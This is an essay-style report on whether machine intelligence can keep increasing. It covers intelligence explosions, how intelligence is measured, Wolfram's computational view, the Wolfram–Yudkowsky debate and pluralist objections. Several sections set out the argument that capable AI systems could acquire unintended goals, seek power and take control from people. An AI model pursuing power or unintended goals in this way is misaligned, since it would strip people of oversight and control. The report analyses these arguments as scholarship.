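# Whether machine intelligence can keep increasing, and how ability differs from human-like behaviour and goals

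## What it would mean for machine intelligence to keep increasing

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design machines more intelligent still. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many later quotations omit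 this condition. Most writers now call an ultraintelligent machine a superintelligence, and many call the explosion the singularity.

Good's argument depends on comparing the intelligence of successive machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In his argument, people build AI, AI soon leads to AI+, and AI+ soon leads to AI++. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, numbers the machines instead. The first creates the second, the second creates the third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. If "more intelligent" has a clear meaning for the first pair of machines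 but not for the tenth, the argument stops at the tenth. Chalmers assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare systems by it, and he grants that someone might deny either assumption.

### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

People mean at least three things when they say machine intelligence keeps increasing. Some mean more computation, which is carrying out definite rules step by step. The number of operations measures how much computation a system does, but not whether the result is useful. Others mean more capability, which is how well a system performs on stated tasks, regardless of its goals or how it works. Still others mean a closer fit to people, either because the system behaves as they do or because its activity serves purposes they recognise.

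A system can do a lot of computation without being able to do any useful task, and it can be very good at one task without being able to do others. The air in a storm moves according to physical laws, in so many places at once that no supercomputer could track all of it. If carrying out rules is computation, the storm does an enormous amount, yet it has no ability at any task people might set. A pocket calculator performs few operations, but it does long division faster and more reliably than anyone alive. Good thought machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination. A chess program can beat every human champion but can do nothing else.

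Suppose the owner of the chess program wants to make it "more intelligent". If the owner runs it on a computer ten times as fast, it can search further ahead and plays somewhat better, so computation and capability both rise. If the owner has it repeat each calculation ten times and discard nine of the results, computation rises tenfold but the program plays no better. If the owner trains it to copy the moves of ordinary club players, including their blunders, it becomes more like a person and worse at chess.

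*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) proposes a test for such meanings: "more intelligent" should mean the same thing when said of two machines as when said of two people. Amount of computation fails this test, because nobody calls one person more intelligent than another for having neurons that fire more often. Chalmers also stipulates that extra speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as extra intelligence. That stipulation is harder to keep for capability, since many tasks have deadlines. A chess program, for example, loses if its clock runs out before it finds the right move. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that intelligence varies along several dimensions, and that separate words for them would make the disputes easier to sort out.

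### Two meanings of "alignment"

A closer fit to people can mean two different things, and the word "alignment" often obscures the difference. In AI safety, it usually means goal alignment, which is whether a system pursues the goals that its makers or users intend. In arguments about what intelligence is, it can also mean human-likeness, which is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people do, including their errors. A champion chess program has goal alignment without human-likeness if it wins games for its owner, as intended, with moves that no person would find. A program that talks exactly like a human swindler and empties its user's bank account has human-likeness without goal alignment. This report uses the two separate terms from here on.

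Goal alignment also comes in degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned because its goal is undesirable, but it gives little cause for concern. An argument that misalignment would lead to catastrophe has to show a much larger departure from what people want.

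### What a precise target would require

Defenders of the claim that machine intelligence will keep increasing need to provide a way to rank systems by intelligence, a reason to think that the ranking has no top within reach, and a link between a system's rank and its power over the world. The claim needs these to be definite enough to be true or false, and to matter as much as they think.

The finishing places in a race show which of any two runners finished ahead (ignoring ties), but not by how much. Someone choosing a house usually has only a partial ordering, in which some pairs are unranked. A mansion is better to live in than a shack, and Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this example to argue that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow comparisons. But a buyer can't rank a large house an hour from work against a small one next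 door to it without deciding how many minutes of commuting a bedroom is worth. Similarly, one machine dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Olle Häggström (2021) uses this standard in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he defines an increase in intelligence as a gain on one or more dimensions with no loss on any other.

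A numerical scale gives the distances between things as well as their order. Ten degrees of warming is the same amount from any starting temperature. A scale of weight also gives ratios, so twenty kilos is twice as heavy as ten, whereas twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten.

Claims about superintelligence differ in what they assume about how intelligence can be measured. Good's definition, leaving aside the word "far", requires only that the machine beat every person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers places AI++ as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, which compares two distances and so requires more than a ranking. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set as a minimum a machine two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or a hundred to a thousand times. Their figure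 makes sense only if intelligence has a scale like that of weight. Showing that no such scale exists would therefore undermine their claim but not Good's definition.

Even where everyone agrees on the ranking, the numbers can mislead. Ord's example is chess. Researchers usually rate players in Elo points, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that basic measure, the ratio of two players' scores is the odds that one beats the other. Suppose each year's best program beats last year's at odds of ten to one. The programs' scores on the basic measure then grow exponentially (1, 10, 100, 1,000), but their Elo ratings grow linearly, by about 400 points a year. Whether chess programs are improving "exponentially" therefore depends on the scale.

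The lack of an agreed measure of intelligence does not settle whether machines could become superintelligent. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated April 1, illustrates this by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The mock argument is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because largeness might mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Yet a container ship is larger than a person. The parody leaves open whether machines would exceed people in most intellectual abilities, as the ship does in most measures of size, or only in narrow dimensions, like the lamp post the paper mentions. Height, weight and volume mostly increase together in large objects, and whether intellectual abilities do so in machines is a question of fact.

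*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more narrowly to the phrase "human-level intelligence". People differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and human skill fits a narrow range of tasks, so "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. This is true, but it barely affects Good's comparison of his machine with the cleverest person at each activity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stipulate a threshold instead. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, they reserve the term superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because experts with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then ask it for the solution. The threshold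 is arbitrary, but it is roughly clear what would count as passing it.

Even if we can rank systems by intelligence, there may be a highest possible level, and people may already be near it. A careful player of noughts and crosses can always force a draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat one. If most intellectual work were like this, machines would soon be unable to improve further. Systems could also keep improving forever but gain little. For example, their accuracy could rise from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, and so on, but never pass 100%. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires a lot of room for improvement above human performance, though not infinite room. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set limits, and argues only that human brains are unlikely to be close to them.

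Greater intelligence does not always bring power over the less intelligent. Carlsmith questions the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also depends on culture and technology, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that one uneducated person without help would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, split intelligence into capability and power for a similar reason. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when machines do much of the work.

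### Coherent, possible, likely

People often confuse three questions about superintelligence: whether the idea is coherent, whether physics allows such a machine, and whether anyone is likely to build one. The differences are easier to see in other examples. The idea of a largest whole number is incoherent. An engine that does useful work forever without fuel is a coherent idea but physically impossible. A skyscraper of solid gold is physically possible, but no one is likely to build one.

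An objection that succeeds on one question may not affect the others. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given good reason to expect growth as fast and prolonged as they describe. He does not say that such an explosion is physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Garfinkel and colleagues observe in a footnote that many academics who worry about the subject already accept that such machines are unlikely soon, but want to prepare for them anyway, as people prepare for pandemics. A modest probability can be enough to support that worry. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for the steps of his argument and put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he raised it to more than 10%.

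### The argument for catastrophic risk

Published versions differ in length. Häggström discusses one with two premises, which he takes from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and Carlsmith uses six. The common core runs as follows:

1. People will build machines that far exceed them at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Such machines would be able to take control away from people.
3. Some of them will have goals that nobody intended, and will seek power in order to reach those goals.
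4. People will therefore lose control of their future permanently.

Most of the disputes about measurement concern step 1. They are about whether "far exceed" has a definite meaning, whether a machine's abilities rise together as computation grows, and how far performance can rise above the human level. Models of how fast the growth could be also bear on step 1. The link from rank to power is relevant to step 2.

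Step 3 involves two disputes about alignment: whether greater ability makes machines behave more like people, and whether it gives them the goals that people intend. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies that ability alone doesn't guarantee those goals. In a 2026 paper, Thorstad questions the second half of step 3 and the move to step 4. He agrees that power would help an agent reach many goals, just as money would help him reach many of his, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Defenders of the argument must show that machines would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful.

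Müller and Cannon object to the argument as a whole because they think it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In step 1, they say, superintelligence covers every human ability, including reflecting on ethics. In the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, the word means only skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Häggström replies that this skill is the only kind of intelligence the argument needs.

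Carlsmith's version of the argument largely avoids the word "intelligence". His first premise concerns systems that plan, understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Denying that intelligence has a single scale is therefore not enough to answer his argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the route to disaster he describes from accidents and misuse, such as people using AI to build weapons. Arguments about those risks rest on different assumptions about what the machines can do.

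These disputes reflect four views of what intelligence is. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram holds that almost all systems of any complexity perform equally sophisticated computations, and that people call computation intelligent when it fits human purposes. Pluralists hold that intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common scale. They also hold that human intelligence is less general than people like to think, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, hold that intelligence is one quantity, an agent's average success across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. The fourth view is that a system's power to steer the world towards the outcomes it prefers is what matters, whether or not anyone calls that power intelligence.

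## The view that intelligence is computation put to human purposes

Stephen Wolfram reached his view of intelligence by running very small programs and looking at what they did. He began in the early 1980s, before he created the mathematical software Mathematica and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. He sets out the resulting argument in *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition* (Wolfram, 2010).

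### Simple rules that behave in complicated ways

The programs were cellular automata. The simplest kind has a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule that turns one row into the next. The colour of each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, which makes 256 possible rules.

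Most of these rules do nothing surprising. Suppose a cell becomes black whenever any of the three cells above it is black. A single black cell then grows into a solid black triangle. Rule 30 takes only a few more words to state. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the upper left cell is black, or at least one of the other two is black. Starting from one black cell (# is black, a dot is white), the first six rows are:

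```
.....#.....
....###....
...##..#...
..##.####..
.##..#...#.
##.####.###
```

In the third row, the middle cell is white because all three cells above it are black, so both conditions hold. The last black cell in that row has a black cell only to its upper left, so just one condition holds. Anyone can continue the pattern with a pencil, but after a few hundred rows much of it looks random. By the time of Wolfram's talk, Mathematica had been using rule 30 to generate random numbers for 23 years. Wolfram calls the rule the most remarkable thing he ever discovered, because engineers expect complicated behaviour to need complicated instructions.

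Some simple rules can run any computer program. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that one machine could do the work of all others if people gave it the right program. Such a machine is called a universal computer. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, published a proof in 2004 that rule 110 is universal. Under rule 110, a cell becomes white if the three cells above it match or if only the upper left one is black, and otherwise becomes black. On a suitable background, the rule produces small patterns that travel sideways and collide. Cook showed how to choose a starting row so that these collisions carry out the steps of any given program.

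### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram generalises from such cases to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. Above a low threshold, he thinks, more complicated systems do not perform more sophisticated computations. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, a conversation for the website Edge, Wolfram (2016) applies this to brains and clouds. A brain takes in input, computes and produces an output, and so does a cloud that responds to the temperatures around it. He first assumed that evolution had made the brain's computations far more sophisticated than the cloud's, but he came to think that they are equivalent, and he says the remark that the weather has a mind of its own is less silly than it sounds.

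The evidence for the principle is uneven. Rule 110 has been proved universal, and Wolfram also cites a universal Turing machine with only two states and three symbols. For the weather, he relies on the principle itself. Intermediate levels exist in theory. In the 1950s the mathematicians Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems are impossible for any computer to solve in general, but still easier than the hardest problems that a universal computer gives rise to. But their examples are artificial, and the principle covers only "almost all" systems, so they don't refute it.

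If the principle is true, it limits prediction. An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a million years without following every orbit, because a formula gives the position directly. Such a shortcut requires the astronomer to use more sophisticated computation than the planet's motion does. When a system's computation is as sophisticated as its observer's, there is no general shortcut. Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible, meaning that its outcome can be found only by running it step by step.

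Irreducible processes still have predictable features, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. In Rule 30, for example, every row from the third onwards begins with two black cells and a white one, so anybody can give the first three cells of the millionth row without working out the rows before it.

### Purpose and the thread of history

If the weather computes as well as a brain does, sophisticated computation is not enough for intelligence. Wolfram still thinks it is necessary, and in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018) he gives the example of a device that can only add two numbers, which few people would call intelligent. He has looked for a further condition that separates intelligent computation from other computation, but has not found one.

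Wolfram compares defining intelligence with defining life. People can recognise life on Earth by its RNA and cell membranes, because all of it shares a history. When scientists wanted to test for life on Mars, they fed sugar to the soil to see whether anything would consume it, which now looks very parochial. He thinks intelligence is similar. The only examples people are sure of belong to a single thread of human history, and they use the word to mean human-like intelligence.

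Several of Wolfram's examples concern signals from space. In the middle of the Atlantic, the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi heard whooshing sounds from the upper atmosphere and guessed that they came from Martians. When astronomers discovered pulsars, which are spinning stars, the regular pulses made people suspect a beacon. Even a message listing the prime numbers might not be evidence of a civilisation, since Wolfram once made up a small cellular automaton that produces the primes just by bouncing a pattern back and forth. He thinks even aliens who could move stars would struggle to advertise themselves, because gravity can produce a triangle without help and a beautiful arrangement might be mistaken for a nebula.

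Purpose is just as hard to define. Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, points out that a falling rock can be described as following a law of motion or as achieving the "goal" of lower potential energy. Machines and brains can also be described either way, and people tend to speak of goals when that description is simpler. In the 2010 talk he considers a stricter test, under which a thing has a purpose if it contains nothing irrelevant to that purpose. Most technology fails this test, because it resembles a computer chip, which is full of leftovers from earlier designs, just as an animal's body is full of leftovers from evolution. In practice, people recognise a chipped flint as a tool because they know something about the people who made tools like it.

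These examples show that a single impressive output is poor evidence of intelligence, but they do less to show that no abstract definition could work. A definition that required success at many different tasks would exclude the prime-generating automaton, which only produces primes, along with the pulsar and the upper atmosphere, without needing to mention human history. Wolfram could answer that someone has to choose the tasks, and that the choice would depend on human purposes. Legg and Hutter try to avoid that problem by counting every computable task.

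### What Wolfram concludes about AI

Answering a question from the public in the online *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2016) said that intelligence exists in many things "with a great deal of equivalence", and that this makes a superintelligence-driven singularity "less plausible". He did not develop the point, but his reasoning seems to be that if nearly everything above a low threshold computes at the same level, there is no higher level for a superintelligence to reach.

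This doesn't rule out the machine that Good described, because his definition concerns capability. Wolfram says Mathematica does symbolic integrals better than any human. A machine that was as far ahead of people at every intellectual activity would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, even if its computations were no more sophisticated than a cloud's. Wolfram doesn't seem to find more capable machines strange. In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), he said that he had long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

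Wolfram also concludes that building AI means selecting, from all possible computations, the ones that people care about. Early researchers named abilities that would prove a machine intelligent, such as playing chess, solving integrals and recognising objects. Machines acquired these one after another, often by methods unlike a person's. When Wolfram|Alpha shows the steps of an integral, it works backwards from the answer to produce steps that people can follow. It would also fail a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person, because it has too much knowledge to pass for one. Wolfram thinks that raw computing ability comes easily and that the hard part of passing such a test is adding the human features.

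Wolfram describes several ways to select computations that serve human purposes. His company lists huge numbers of small programs and tests each one for some useful property, much as Edison tested materials for light-bulb filaments. The programs that pass are often efficient but incomprehensible. Wolfram also describes training a neural network on 30 million images until it could recognise about 10,000 kinds of object. A third method is to give people a precise language for their goals. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, he presents his own programming language as a way to mould computation to what people want. Language models also need some shaping of this kind. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he says developers have to build complicated "harnesses" around them for medicine, law or teaching, including a layer that turns the model's output into actions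 such as booking a flight.

But "computations that people care about" includes both human-like computations and useful ones. The integral program is extremely useful but not very human-like. Someone who wants a convincing conversation partner has reason to limit a machine to roughly human performance, but someone who wants a drug or a proof does not. Machines whose computations are chosen for human purposes can therefore still be far better than people at achieving them.

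Wolfram's third conclusion, in the Edge conversation, is that machines can increasingly carry out goals, but there is no way to automate inventing them. People get their goals from their biology, psychology and the culture they grew up in. A box on a desk that thinks as well as any brain would have none of these, so it would not have human goals unless people supplied them.

Computation on its own may well have no particular purpose, but a machine could still acquire goals that nobody wrote down. Wolfram has kept 25 years of his email and 20 years of his keystrokes, and he thinks he should be able to train a system on them to do what he does, perhaps better. If this worked, the system would pick up many of his aims without anyone listing them. He also expects people to let machines choose for them because the advice will usually be good, though he once followed an early satellite navigation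 device onto a pier in Boston Harbor. And if a system has a goal whenever goals are the simplest way to describe its behaviour, as he suggests with the falling rock, a machine can have goals that nobody intended.

### Larger brains and degrees of intelligence

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), Wolfram returned to the idea of minds greater than human ones. He says there would be little to discuss if the question were about "computation in general", since that reaches its highest level of sophistication almost at once. But brains do something more limited. A human brain receives signals from a few million sensors, mostly in the eyes and skin, and reduces them to a single stream of decisions about what to do next. It can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason people can't run a computer program in their heads.

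Brains cope with an irreducible world by using its pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts make prediction possible. The concept "rock", for example, lets a person treat countless different images as one kind of thing and predict what will happen if they kick a rock. Scientific progress is largely the discovery of more such shortcuts. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026) describes science as a bridge between everything that happens in the world and the "thin set of things" that people can understand.

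A larger brain could hold more of these shortcuts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram wonders whether a larger brain could manage millions. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of internal groupings that resemble concepts, most of which have no human name. A larger brain might also follow more deeply nested sentences, notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn, or control more moving parts at once. People can fly helicopters, but they could not control quadcopters until digital flight controllers took over most of the control. Wolfram adds that neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in capability as they have grown.

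Wolfram still allows for degrees of intelligence. He proposes comparing minds by the size of the region they occupy in the "ruliad", his name for the combined result of all possible computations. He thinks human minds are clearly not at the top. He compares a person facing a much larger mind to a dog that listens to a conversation about philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". Chalmers makes much the same point with his comparison to a mouse in his definition of AI++.

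The ranking is incomplete, though. A mind that has every concept another has, and more, can reasonably be placed higher. But Wolfram says that two brains of the same size may have different concepts. A dog that knows the world mainly by smell has concepts that would be little use to an animal that relies on sight. Ranking two such minds would require measuring the regions they occupy, and Wolfram gives no method for doing so. Counting concepts would not be enough, because he is unsure how many of a neural network's groupings are useful outside the network. Usefulness depends on what a creature can do and what it wants, so purposes still matter for comparing two minds when neither has all the other's concepts.

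Wolfram can consistently hold that almost all complicated systems compute at the same level and that some minds understand more than others, because a mind could exceed a human one by having more shortcuts, without its computations being more sophisticated. But then the principle doesn't support the doubt about superintelligence that he drew from it in 2016. His essay does imply that no brain-like system could completely overcome irreducibility. He also thinks that a mind that covered the whole ruliad would no longer be a mind, since it would have no single thread of experience. Both limits still allow minds very far beyond human ones.

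### What a system can compute and how fast

Universality concerns what a system can compute with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from 1985 and a modern supercomputer are both universal if memory can be added as needed. The old machine could run a modern weather model correctly, but far too slowly to forecast the next day's weather in time.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson builds a general criticism on this difference in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He argues that philosophers often ask whether a machine could do something, when it is more informative to ask how the time and memory it needs grow with the size of the problem. He considers a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Such a table is possible in principle for any conversation of limited length. But with a vocabulary of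 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Much of what is impressive about a brain is that it produces sensible replies with so few resources that it fits in a skull, and equivalence in the sense of universality leaves that out.

Rule 110 shows how large the difference can be. Cook's proof translated ordinary programs into rule 110 through several intermediate systems. One of them stored information as something like tally marks, so the running time grew exponentially with the length of the original computation. If the time doubled with each step, a program of 100 steps would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, or around forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a better translation, for which the time grows only as a fixed power of the original.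 This helps Wolfram's case, because it shows that a very simple rule can be universal without being hopelessly slow.

But systems that are equally efficient in theory can still differ a lot in practice. Wolfram guesses that running useful programs on his tiny Turing machine might slow them by "a factor of 10,000, maybe more". He thinks this would hardly matter for a computer built from molecules, because it would have so many molecules. But if two machines of similar size played chess and one was 10,000 times slower, it would need nearly three hours for a move that took the other a second.

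Computational irreducibility makes speed more valuable. When the only way to learn an outcome is to run every step, whoever runs the steps faster learns it first. If there were always a shortcut formula, a slow thinker who knew it could beat a fast one who didn't.

### Could a waterfall play chess?

A related objection concerns what it takes for a physical object to perform a computation. In the 1980s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a loose enough definition, every ordinary object performs every computation of a certain basic kind, because it is enough that the object's states can be matched with the steps of the computation. For example, someone could film a waterfall and write a table that pairs its state at each second with a move in a brilliant game of chess. On the loose definition, the waterfall would then count as having played that game.

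All the chess ability came from the table. Whoever wrote it had to know which moves were good, either from skill or from a chess program. A clock could have replaced the waterfall, since each tick could stand for the next move. The table also fails as soon as the opponent plays something unexpected, because the water falls in the same way whatever happens on the board.

In the same essay, Aaronson turns this into a test by asking whether, for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program that never consults it and needs about the same time and memory. He conjectures that there always is. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing. A chess computer passes the test easily, because a player who has been consulting one gets much worse without it. Rule 110 also passes, because a mechanical procedure turns a chess program into a starting row without requiring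 anyone to know the moves in advance, and running the rule then produces the moves.

Wolfram's best reply is that Putnam claims every object performs every computation, while he claims only that most complicated objects perform some computation as sophisticated as any other. The waterfall performs a computation that nobody wants, and he never said it was chess. He could even say that the table supports him, since its author was trying to connect an alien computation to a human purpose and had to make the connection from scratch.

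The reply preserves the principle but makes it irrelevant to capability. If a waterfall can be as sophisticated as a brain and still be useless for chess, equal sophistication implies nothing about which tasks a system can do. A machine could likewise be only as sophisticated as a human brain and still much better at everything people care about.

Wolfram sometimes makes a stronger claim, which is more vulnerable to the objection. In the Edge conversation he imagines a future in which a trillion people exist as software in a box, and someone compares the box with a rock next to it. Electrons do elaborate things inside both, but he says the difference is that the activity in the box came from the history of human civilisation. He made a similar comparison in 2010 and said that there is "no abstract computational way to distinguish" the two lumps of material.

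Aaronson's test suggests looking at how much of the work a decoder must do. If a fairly simple decoder could turn the box's electrical activity into answers to questions sent into it, the box would be doing the thinking. To get sensible answers from the rock, the decoder would have to do the thinking itself. This difference would exist even for an observer who knew nothing about human history, although it might be hard to discover. The box's activity might look like random noise, as Wolfram notes efficient mobile-phone signals do, but an outsider's failure to find the decoder would not show that there was none. Human purposes may explain why anyone chooses conversation or chess as the task, but how much a system contributes to performing the chosen task is a fact about the system.

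### The discussion with Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. The recording, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), runs for more than four hours. Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk", remarking that people would not speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025).

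Wolfram and Yudkowsky disagreed first about how to measure intelligence. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a forum post critical of Wolfram, quotes a machine-made transcript of the first hour of their discussion. Wolfram rejects the idea of a "single index of smart" and says he never believed in general intelligence as a measure for people either, since he is good at some things and bad at others. The post interprets him as accepting that one person can outdo another at a particular task. Yudkowsky's argument requires little more than this. He thinks the danger comes from a system's power to steer the world towards outcomes it prefers, and a machine could have more of that power than people do even if no single index of intelligence exists.

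They also disagreed about whether human extinction would be objectively bad. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets a little darker whenever somebody dies. Wolfram replied that he agreed "viscerally" but found the claim hard to defend scientifically. He said that ethics is about how people feel, and that some people might put the planet ahead of humanity. This position follows from his view that there are no abstract purposes, but it has little bearing on whether machines will kill people, which is a question of fact. One commenter on the post observed that a government doesn't have to solve ethics before making policy, because it can take people's preferences as given.

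According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, an account by a listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears, Wolfram argued that an AI might understand physics in a way that was valid but completely alien to people. He accepted that the AI would still appear to human observers to obey the familiar laws. The listener objects that people can therefore keep their own description of the world and ask whether, in those terms, the machine's actions would leave them alive.

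According to the same account, the conversation became more productive in the second hour, when Wolfram asked where a machine's unwanted goals might come from. He considered how small accidents in training could affect what a system does later, and seemed to allow that an AI would probably end up with at least one subgoal that nobody had intended. This was a concession, because he had said that inventing goals can't be automated. His wider theory also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. If purposes come from a particular history rather than from computation itself, a machine with a different history need not share human purposes, however capable it becomes.

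Wolfram did not accept that a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually be deadly. The listener describes Wolfram's intuition with an analogy to mollusc shells, which come in many shapes, each with some place in the environment. Perhaps machines with strange goals would also find places and leave room for people. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable machine would take resources that people need, whatever its final goal. Wolfram ended by asking him for firmer calculations, because they did not share the same intuitions. The listener found this exasperating after hours of argument, but it was a fair request. The mollusc analogy also needs more support, because molluscs compete with one another at roughly equal strength, while Yudkowsky is concerned about a competitor far stronger than all the rest.

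## The view that intelligence is many abilities with no common scale

Wolfram told Yudkowsky that he did not believe in a "single index of smart". Pluralists, who see intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, make this their central objection to superintelligence, arguing that a machine can't keep moving up a common scale if there isn't one.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a popular version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium. He objects that people picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and future machines off the chart. If that were right, we should be able to rank an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, but nobody has a measurement that would let us. A squirrel can remember the locations of several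 thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects future machines to be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

Kelly also compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Every living species has come through the same three billion years of reproduction, so all are equally evolved. But equally evolved species can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed. The list of animals is better evidence, though it shows only that some pairs of minds have no clear order. Other pairs may still have one, as the mansion and the shack do.

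### Why an overall score depends on its weights

One way to compare minds with uneven abilities is to test them on many tasks and average their scores. Suppose system A is excellent at proving theorems and poor at repairing household appliances, system B is better at repairs, and the two translate about equally well.

| | Theorems | Repairs | Translation | Average, equal weights | Average, theorems counted twice |
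|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 68.3 | 66.3 |

B leads if all three tasks count equally, but A leads if theorems count twice, even though neither system has changed. Averaging is also a choice. Someone who thought a mind was only as good as its weakest ability would compare the lowest scores, 40 and 60, and prefer B. Someone looking for a specialist would compare the highest scores, 90 and 80, and prefer A.

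The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, turn this problem into a general argument. They imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, weights each one and combines the results into one number, perhaps with a rule that severe incompetence at an important task lowers the whole score. A system might score 3.56 under this "Model X", but there would always be a "Model Y", about equally plausible, that gave a very different score.

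How much the choice of weights matters depends on how uneven the scores are. If one system scored about 90 on everything and another about 40, every reasonable set of weights would put the first ahead. Human abilities seem to correlate to some extent. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a critic of superintelligence, accepts in an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective that IQ is fairly stable across a person's life and predicts much of what people associate with intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel lean towards the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have several distinct intelligences. But their argument doesn't need Gardner to be right, because even if skill at puzzles goes with wider abilities in people, it may not in machines. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show that they can do everything a person with the same score can.

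### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The usual story of AI progress follows this line from "narrow" systems that do one thing, through artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, to superintelligence. The model concerns order rather than speed, but claims about speed depend on it, because saying that intelligence grows exponentially requires a scale to measure it on.

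They think the human level is a poor reference point on this line. It moves, as it did when people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. It also favours whatever people are good at. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have general intelligence. People have tiny working memories and do arithmetic slowly, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

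Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Because there are countless goals and environments, and no single correct way to divide and weigh them, they describe general intelligence as a matter of degree in a huge number of dimensions rather than along a single line.

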